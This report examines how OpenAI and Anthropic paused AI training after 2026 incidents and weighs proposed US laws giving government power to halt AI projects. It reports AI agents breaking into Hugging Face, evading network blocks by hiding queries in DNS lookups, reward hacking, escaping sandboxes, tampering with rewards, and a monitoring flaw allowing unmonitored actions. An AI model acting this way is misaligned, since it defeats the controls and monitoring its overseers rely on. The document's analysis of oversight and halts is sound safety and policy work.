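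*Anthropic has some alignment problems*, an outside commentary, argues that the alert to a human is the essential part, because a classifier that only blocks attempts will eventually fail. It also judges that the training pause probably cost much more than the evaluation pause, though it seemed smaller than OpenAI's. Anthropic did not give exact dates or the share of training affected, so these comparisons are hard to check.

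A narrow pause disrupts less work than a full one, but it is effective only if the developer knows which training environments are dangerous. Anthropic had reason to doubt that it could identify them. In spring 2026 its teams were producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. In a later follow-up, it admitted that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed.

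### What outsiders could verify

Nearly all the public evidence about what stopped, for how long and why it restarted comes from the companies. They disclosed some embarrassing facts, such as the failed automatic stop, but each judged for itself when it was ready to resume. By contrast, Japan's nuclear regulator inspected TEPCO's plant before lifting its ban.

The closest thing to an outside check at OpenAI was a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI safety. Each sent one researcher to work inside the company from 21 July to 11 August, with access to code, documents and some technical staff, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The reviewers found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions unmonitored.

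In the pilot, researchers assessed the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, before most of the improvements that OpenAI gave as grounds for resuming, so the pilot did not test whether OpenAI was ready to restart. OpenAI said it had since fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive information. Anthropic said in August that it planned an independent review with METR.

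### How to stop a training run

If nothing has gone wrong, staff save a checkpoint and then stop the run. A full checkpoint contains the model's weights and the optimiser state, a record of recent adjustments that the training method uses to calculate the next one. It also records how far the run has got through its data. For example, a model with a trillion weights might need 2 bytes per weight to run and another 12 to continue training. The full checkpoint would be about 14 terabytes, but someone who stole only the 2 terabytes needed to run the model could still use it.

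Developers save checkpoints regularly because processors fail. If they save one every hour and someone stops the run without warning, the run loses half an hour of work on average, so there is little reason to delay an emergency stop to save another checkpoint.

A reinforcement learning run has three parts to stop: the processors that update the model's weights, the processors that run copies of the model as agents attempting tasks, and the machines that host the tasks. If staff shut down only the first, the model stops learning but the agents can still act. In an emergency, staff should cut the agents' network access and stop them before dealing with the rest. Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done, such as copying a file to another machine, so staff have to check for such actions separately.

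Next, staff isolate the affected machines from the internet and from each other. They may want to leave the power on to preserve evidence, as CISA wanted for machines running SolarWinds Orion. Isolation is hard because some routes to the internet do not look like internet access. In September, OpenAI's systems blocked the agent's direct attempt to reach the chatbot. The agent then hid its questions in Domain Name System (DNS) lookups, which computers use to find the addresses of websites, and a service outside OpenAI passed the questions on to the chatbot.

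Stored weights need at least as much protection during a pause as before, since a thief could copy them while staff are busy with the incident. In the spring, Anthropic cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems holding weights, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Investigators also need the logs of what the agents did, ideally in storage that neither the agents nor the team running the training can change. The flaw that METR and Redwood found shows why a log with no sign of misbehavior is weak evidence if agents may have been able to avoid monitoring.

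Moving work to a safer environment can take much longer than stopping it. A training task may depend on a live website or a service shared with other jobs, which staff have to replace. OpenAI now gives its agents a stored copy of the web instead of live access. This change can break tasks, for example if the page containing the answer is missing from the copy. Anthropic found that tasks a model can solve only by cheating contribute heavily to bad behaviour, so a careless move could make the model less safe. Staff therefore need to check that each task still works after the move.

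To resume, staff load the checkpoint, run it briefly and compare the results with those from just before the stop. They can then add processors and riskier tasks in steps. OpenAI similarly ran smaller jobs before its largest one. Small runs are a good way to find broken software and faulty monitoring, but they may not reveal behaviour that emerges only after more training.

### When nobody can trust the checkpoint

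A run can continue from its latest checkpoint if the incident exposed a fault only in the surrounding systems. If the model has learned something harmful, or the training data was faulty, restarting from that checkpoint brings the problem back.

In February 2026, while Anthropic was training Mythos Preview, the model began reward hacking, which means earning high scores without doing the task properly. It wrote notes to "the reviewer" even when nobody had mentioned one, and added excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from a checkpoint saved before the behaviour appeared.

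The time lost by returning to an earlier checkpoint depends on how quickly staff notice the problem. Suppose a fault enters a run on day 10, staff discover it on day 25, and the run stays paused until day 39. If the checkpoint from day 25 is sound, training continues from there. If staff have to return to the checkpoint from day 10, they need another 15 days to catch up, so the incident delays training by 29 days instead of 14. Discovery can take a long time. For example, Anthropic did not detect the reward hacking in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, until late in training.

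Faulty tasks can affect many training runs. In April 2026 Anthropic froze all changes to its RL environments for about a month and asked the teams responsible to test and repair them. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using, and each repaired environment had to pass a new review before entering another training run. Freezing changes to training material is different from stopping the processors.

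Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which models could cheat or already had. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did nothing as severe. The experiment used a far higher concentration of faulty environments than an ordinary run would, so it does not show that a few would have the same effect. Still, the result is reason to test any checkpoint trained on faulty environments, even if no intruder has touched it.

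OpenAI went further in September and abandoned the model that had got around its network restrictions, "even though the existing reward signal already correctly penalised this behaviour". More training might have removed the behaviour, but OpenAI would have had to prove that the model had not merely learned to hide it. Starting with another model avoided having to prove this.

An intruder who can write to a company's storage could also alter the weights or the training data. Staff can calculate a digital fingerprint of each checkpoint when they save it and keep the fingerprint elsewhere. If the file is later changed, its fingerprint will no longer match. This method can't detect data corrupted before the save, so investigators also need to know when the intruder first got in, and staff should go back to a checkpoint from before that date. There is no public sign that anyone altered a checkpoint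 in the 2026 incidents.

### What idle processors cost

Neither company has published a full cost for its pauses. OpenAI said only that meeting its new security standards had involved "great cost and delays to frontier research". The figures below are for a hypothetical company with 100,000 processors, each costing $2 an hour.

| What happens | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| All processors idle for a day | 100,000 × $2 × 24 | $4.8 million |
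| All idle for two weeks | $4.8 million × 14 | $67 million |
| 60% do other useful work for two weeks | 40% of $67 million | $27 million |
| Staff discard and repeat three days of training | $4.8 million × 3 | $14 million |

The $2 price is an assumption, and the real price depends on the type of processor and whether the company owns or rents it. The totals scale with the price, so at $3 an hour the two-week figures would be about $101 million and $40 million. If an emergency stop lost half an hour's work on average, that would cost $100,000 at the original price, far less than the cost of even one idle day.

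The $27 million figure also depends on the other work being worth as much as the training it replaces. If that work is worth only half as much, the loss rises to $47 million. The full $67 million counts the whole cluster as stopped even though most of it is busy, much like NNSA's upper estimate for Los Alamos. OpenAI's summer pause left plenty of other work for its processors. The September pause covered more, so a larger share of them may have been idle.

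The calculation excludes the cost of investigating the incident. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI probably spent $4 million to $15 million on computing to investigate the Hugging Face attack, roughly the cost of one to three idle days in the illustration.

Staff time is another missing cost. In the spring, before the July incidents, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and set conditions each team had to meet before returning to its old job. Most teams had met them by early summer. If each engineer costs the company $500,000 a year and the work took three months, it would have cost about $19 million, not counting delays to their product work.

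Delayed revenue could be larger than any of these. If a new model would bring in $50 million a week, releasing it two weeks late postpones $100 million in sales, and the company loses some of that for good if customers choose a competitor. But the pause may cause no delay, as with TEPCO's reactor, if something else, such as safety tests or an unfinished data centre, would have held up the release anyway.

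There is a small saving too, because idle processors use less electricity.

The safeguards introduced during a pause can eventually cost more than the pause. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors (inference means running a model, not training it). If half of the 100,000 processors were running monitored models, the monitoring would need the equivalent of another 10,000 processors, at $480,000 a day. That would match the $27 million cost of idle time after eight weeks and reach about $175 million after a year.

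## Proposals for government power to halt large AI projects

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to restart training, because no American law clearly lets the government order a developer to stop training a model. Several proposals would create that power, but none had become law by early December 2026. President Trump opposes slowing the industry.

### What existing laws can stop

The European Commission has the clearest standing power. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, it can require the provider of a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) to meet its legal duties, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026 and include fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act largely exempts research and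 development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission could remove a model from sale in Europe while its developer kept training the next one.

To halt a large AI project, an American president would have to adapt a law written for another purpose. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 allows a president to block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest, after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. A president could use it against a foreign customer or investor, but it is poorly suited to stopping an American company from training a model in its own American data centre. The Defense Production Act, which is meant to get things made, lets a president put government orders ahead of others and allocate materials. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report their largest training runs, and President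 Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

Export controls have had the most effect in practice, though the June order against Anthropic had a doubtful legal basis and did not restrict training. The Commerce Department could slow training indirectly by refusing licences for foreign staff or for chips going to data centres abroad.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Neither gives officials an emergency power to halt a project.

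| Law | Can it stop training? | Can it stop release? | Can it stop use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Not directly | Yes, in the EU | Yes, in the EU, by withdrawal or recall |
| US emergency economic powers | Only where a foreign interest is involved | Only to foreigners | Only by foreigners |
| US export controls | Indirectly, through chips and foreign staff | To foreign persons, on disputed grounds | By foreign persons, on disputed grounds |
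| California and New York laws | No | No | No |

In September Trump said that existing authorities gave the government adequate tools, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The June order partly supports him, since officials found a way to withdraw a model within days. They would have much more trouble finding a lawful way to stop a training run.

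In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers, before training a large model, to build the ability to shut it down completely. The shutdown had to cover the training run, the model and every copy under the developer's control. The bill applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them for something risky. The federal bills of 2026 include both numbers.

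### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced *The FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill, H.R. 9925, as pending in committee. Most of the bill concerns safety frameworks, audits and incident reports, but Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model. Policy Gradients, a newsletter that favours the bill, calls this a "unique provision".

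A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A cluster of 100,000 processors, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would pass that threshold in about 29 days. The Secretary must find an "imminent catastrophic risk". The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

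According to the summary, "imminent" means that a catastrophic *risk* is present or impending, so the harm itself need not be close. Read literally, the condition would cover a model for years if it created a small but material chance of disaster throughout that time.

The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent to wait. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide. A provisional order lapses after at most 45 days. A final order needs a written finding with reasons, lasts 90 days, and can be renewed for up to 90 days at a time on a fresh finding. With one renewal, a halt could last up to 225 days.

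Every order must state the criteria for ending it and describe any repair that would remove the danger. The Secretary must lift the order when the developer meets those criteria or the risk has passed, and has 14 days to answer a request to lift it. Anthropic had none of these protections in June. An order may also cover only certain users, purposes or channels, so the Secretary could stop public access to a model while allowing safety research to continue.

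### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a different bill on 23 July. Lieu argued that the June episode showed the need for it, because the federal government had improvised with a "blunt trade instrument" that left no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) would require companies to keep the ability to stop a model answering requests, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, could order any of these steps after a "covered incident". The response would have to be proportionate, so it might begin with limits on speed or on one capability. Officials drafting the rules would also have to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure and whether users could switch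 to an earlier version.

The bill covers systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power. At $2 an hour for each processor, a cluster of 100,000 would reach that in three weeks. The company must also sell access to the technology and earn at least $500 million a year from it. Although the bill is about models slipping out of control, it would not cover a developer that kept its most capable model for its own use and sold nothing else that qualified. The FRONTIER Act explicitly covers internal use.

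The Kill Switch Act also does not mention training. An order to stop inference would still halt most reinforcement learning, though perhaps not the earlier stages of training.

Covered incidents include sabotaging a shutdown, hiding actions from monitors, pursuing unintended goals, and unintended conduct that causes ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Events during structured testing are excluded, so Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* suggests that the bill might not have applied when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the incident that prompted much of the bill's publicity. A government lawyer could reply that the bill defines structured testing as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. OpenAI's September incident would probably fall under the bill more clearly because it happened during ordinary training, although it did far less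 damage.

The bill's greatest weakness is that it sets no expiry date for a halt and no criteria for restarting work. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the request is denied if the Secretary does not answer within five days.

### Bans, safety cases and a treaty

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress creates an agency to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The law firm says the abilities that define superintelligence in the bill include speeding up AI research, entering secured systems without permission, and continuing to run when a human tries to shut the system down. Some 2026 models have arguably shown the first two, so the ban's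 reach depends heavily on whether a system must meet every criterion or only some.

Like the 2014 gain-of-function pause, this halt would end only when the government acted, however good a developer's safeguards were.

A developer could win permission to resume work by making a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Affirmative safety* (2024), by Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, proposes that anyone developing or deploying high-risk AI should have to show that the risks stay below an agreed threshold. Applied to a training run, this would mean stopping at set points until the developer had made its case. The burden of proof would move from the government to the company, and a halt would no longer require an incident. But nobody can yet prove much about what a model will do after more training, so a strict regulator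 might never approve a run, and a lenient one would be approving runs on weak evidence.

Senate negotiators have discussed a milder proposal. Its "duty of care" would let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions and send in government auditors. The negotiators also wanted a power to block the release of unsafe models, though companies could challenge a block in federal court, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. They had not settled the details by mid-September.

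The FRONTIER Act would not require a safety case. Independent verifiers would assess the very largest developers at least every six months, but training could continue in the meantime. Before training, the Act would require only an up-to-date ownership statement and a fee from a large developer, with a penalty of $10,000 a day for noncompliance.

The most detailed international proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training AI models with more than 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Members would have to keep AI chips in registered, monitored facilities, with an exception for small groups of chips.

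| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk | Loss of control, concealment or serious harm | The law taking effect | States joining |
| Authority | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary | Congress, then a new agency | Member states and a joint body |
| Scope | Training, release and internal use of named models | Running models and user access | Advanced development; release of superintelligence | Large training runs, some research, chips |
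| Exceptions | Order can be limited to certain people or uses | Graduated measures, fallback to older versions | None described in the law firm's summary | Smaller runs, some under monitoring |
| Time limit | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | None | Until the agency exists | No fixed date |
| Restart condition | Stated in each order | None stated | Creation of the agency | Agreement that it is safe to proceed |

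The theft of model weights fits awkwardly into both House bills. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer must report a theft within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened, but the Secretary can order a halt only if there is an imminent catastrophic risk. The Kill Switch Act counts a model gaining unauthorised access to its own weights as a loss of control, but its list of such events does not include theft of the weights by a person.

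Either bill would have to be reintroduced in the Congress that meets in January 2027, because unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In practice, a halt power would need either Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto. With both chambers full, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even if every Democrat voted for it, up to 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators would have to join them.

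### Carrying out a stop and checking it

Under either House bill, the developer would carry out the halt, and no official could stop the machines directly. This is the only practical arrangement at present, because the company's staff know which machines run what. OpenAI's confusion in September over whether a run should have stopped automatically shows that companies need to rehearse halts.

After a halt order, the Kill Switch Act would require the company to preserve the model's weights and activity records, notify users where it can, and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied. Officials would then have to verify this through audits, operating data, on-site inspection or other forensic work. Inspection is an old method, and inspectors spent thousands of hours at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa nuclear plant. But few people are qualified to inspect an AI cluster. The nearest precedent, METR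 and Redwood Research's pilot review at OpenAI, was small, and the reviewers had no power to compel anything.

Governments could also enforce a halt through cloud providers. These companies can already suspend a customer, and their billing records show how many processors the customer used and for how long, though they usually cannot see what the processors were computing. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs. This check works best for developers that rent computing power, since a developer that owns its data centres is its own provider.

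Every large data centre has electricity and network records, but using them to verify an AI halt is mostly a research idea. If all of a data centre's processors go idle, an inspector can easily see the drop in power use. If the company instead moves 60% of them to permitted work, consumption falls by at most 40%, and the inspector cannot tell from the meter what the processors still running are doing. Network records can help by showing whether a cluster is still serving customers or exchanging data with other sites. Power data is therefore good evidence of a complete shutdown but not of a partial one, which a government is more likely to order.

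Chips could eventually help governments verify or enforce a halt. Some current data-centre chips can already produce a signed statement of the software and security settings they are running. Researchers are still working on designs that would record a chip's work for inspectors, or disable the chip unless it receives a fresh licence. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a language model, Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in their memory while the developer keeps a record of the training. Inspectors could then repeat short stretches of the recorded computation to check that it produces the snapshots.

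Such inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 1% of a company's chips were doing forbidden work and inspectors checked 300 at random, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one violation, whether the company had 50,000 chips or a million. The calculation assumes that each check is reliable and that the inspectors have a complete list of chips. A treaty would depend most on that list, which is why the draft agreement strongly emphasizes registering hardware.

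### Why a halt cannot bring back stolen weights

A thief who steals model weights takes a copy, so shutting down the developer's original does not affect the stolen version. An order under the FRONTIER Act would not bind the thief either, because it would cover only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them.

A halt can still stop a theft in progress. Copying the 2 terabytes needed to run the trillion-weight model in the earlier example would take about four and a half hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If staff cut the connection after an hour, the thief has less than a quarter of the file, which is usually of little use. A government order will nearly always come too late, since the legal deadline just for reporting the incident is 72 hours, so the developer has to be able to cut the connection without waiting for permission.

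After model weights are stolen, a halt can protect what the thief did not take, such as newer checkpoints, training code, and passwords that would let the thief get back in. This is a reason to isolate the systems that store weights and check who can reach them. It is a weaker reason to stop training on machines the intruder never touched, or to withdraw the model from customers, some of whom may be using it to defend themselves. Stopping the developer's progress also gives whoever holds the stolen copy time to catch up.

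### Would a halt hand the lead to rivals?

Trump's main argument is that the United States is ahead of China and should not slow down. In September he told reporters, "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot," and said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", the Los Angeles Times reported. He has also called the idea that AI will destroy the world a hoax, and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would ruin them.

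On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development of AI capabilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Their position is more coherent than Trump allowed. A company that pauses alone falls behind its competitors, so it has good reason to prefer a rule that slows everyone. OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge. But it is much easier for a company to agree that the industry should slow down than to accept an official's power to stop its own product, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that it is unclear how much oversight the companies would accept. The accord that several of them signed with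 Trump in September is voluntary.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail closed ones by about four months. If open models kept improving at their usual pace, a two-week halt to work on the best closed model would reduce its lead to about three and a half months. A seven-month halt, roughly what the FRONTIER Act would allow with one renewal, would leave it about three months behind.

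The comparison is useful for scale, but it has several limits:

- The estimate compares models that have been released, and a developer may have much better ones in-house. Its real lead could be longer than four months.
- Followers learn from leaders, partly by training on their models' answers. If the leader stops, they may slow down too.
- A halt rarely stops everything. A company that cannot train may still improve its software or prepare its next run.
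- Open and closed do not mean Chinese and American. A halt on one American company would leave its American competitors free to continue.

Trump's objection is much stronger against the Sanders and Casar bill than against a two-week halt at one company. The short halt would hardly change the national position, whatever its effect on the company, while the bill would stop the leading American developers together for as long as Congress took to build an agency. Only an agreement with China could fully answer the objection to the bill. Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in September to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety, but that falls far short of inspecting each other's data centres.

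### Could the work simply move?

A developer could respond to a halt by training in another country. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by binding the company, its affiliates and its successors rather than a particular building. An order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs or weights, so a developer could not avoid it by renaming the project.

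Large training runs are also harder to relocate than most research, because they need tens of thousands of scarce chips and a great deal of power. Developers are therefore unlikely to move abroad in response to a short emergency order. A move is more plausible over several years, since investors could build the next data centres in a more permissive country. Export controls on chips give the US government some influence over where those centres are built, and in November members of both parties were pressing to tighten the controls. The 2014 research pause reached Fouchier's Dutch laboratory because it depended on American money. Dependence on American chips could extend a halt on AI projects abroad in the same way, but only while that dependence lasts.

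### Do officials know enough?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he also warns of a false baseline of safety, in which companies do only the official minimum. He is probably right about speed, because an agent can do serious damage in the hours it takes officials to learn what happened. But many dangers last longer than a single intrusion, and a decision within days would still help with those.

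The FRONTIER Act creates an under secretary for AI security to supply the expertise. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises how little the bill does to establish that office. The bill's provisions on evidence are also loose. Before making a final finding, the Secretary must prepare a technical assessment only if the department has already published relevant methods. The Secretary must consult the under secretary but may ignore the advice.

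The licensed verifiers are a partial remedy, because their continuing access to the largest developers would let them know a company far better than an official arriving after an incident. They would have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours of identifying it. But the developers would hire them, and the bill would make them immune from lawsuits over a disaster except for wilful misconduct. The Government Accountability Office would have to report every year on whether they were really independent. Y-12 showed the need for such a check, because federal officials there had trusted the contractor's self-assessments.

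Officials' judgement should be compared with the companies' own, which has also been poor, as Anthropic's audits before the 2026 incidents showed. Officials would add most by asking awkward questions, which companies are worst at because they have products to launch.

### Could a president abuse the power?

The libertarian Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* argues that a power to shut down models would let a government punish companies it dislikes or censor their products' output. It calls for clear thresholds, a named agency, the burden of proof on the government, and a judge's approval before any shutdown. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon before the June order makes such abuse more than a theoretical worry.

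The FRONTIER Act meets some of these demands. It names the official, puts the burden on the Secretary at the hearing and requires a copy of each order to reach Congress within three days. Its provisions for court review are surprisingly weak. No judge may review a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one, except to decide whether the law is constitutional. A court would never rule on the merits of a provisional order that the Secretary lifted after 18 days, the length of the June controls. Even a final order would stand unless a judge found it arbitrary or unlawful.

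The Kill Switch Act does better on this point, because a company can petition a federal appeals court as soon as it receives an order. The company needs that right more because the order has no fixed end date. The best parts of the two bills could easily be combined by adding the other bill's clear restart criteria and expiry date to the Kill Switch Act's early access to a court. Cato's demand that a judge approve orders in advance could delay the response to an emergency, but an order that lapsed after a week unless a judge extended it would address most of Cato's concern.

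The FRONTIER Act also tries to prevent a repeat of Lutnick's June order. It would make Section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It is doubtful that this would have stopped the order. The order cited foreign military intelligence and emerging technology, so the Commerce Department could have argued that its grounds were different.

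### Would companies stop reporting incidents?

If reporting an accident can lead to a halt, a company has a reason to hide it. Suppose a developer expects an even chance that a report will bring a two-week halt costing $67 million, the price of idling every processor in the earlier example. Reporting then costs it $33.5 million on average. Under the FRONTIER Act, concealment could bring a fine of up to $1 million a day. If the developer hides the incident for 100 days and has a one in four chance of being caught, it expects to pay at most $25 million. With these invented but reasonable numbers, the fine alone does not make reporting less expensive than concealment.

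Larger fines would give companies less reason to conceal incidents, and so would a better chance of discovery. The bill gives verifiers access to unredacted records and lets members of the public, who would include employees, report incidents confidentially. A more precise halt power would also help. A company has less to fear from disclosing an incident if it expects an order that covers one model, states the repair needed, and guarantees a decision within 14 days of a request for the model's release than if it expects a letter like Lutnick's. The Kill Switch Act makes voluntary disclosure a factor in setting fines, but does not guarantee leniency about the halt itself.

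It is mildly reassuring that OpenAI and Anthropic still published accounts of their agents' break-ins and escapes after the June order, when both knew that the federal government could take a model off the market overnight. But these are only the incidents that became public, and neither company faced a law under which its own report could have started a halt. The bill only slightly separates collecting reports from ordering halts, since the under secretary who receives the reports also advises the Secretary on whether to stop the work. Aviation regulators have long handled a similar conflict by having a separate body collect pilots' reports of their own mistakes and remove the names. An AI law could do the same for near misses, while keeping reports mandatory for thefts and serious losses of control.
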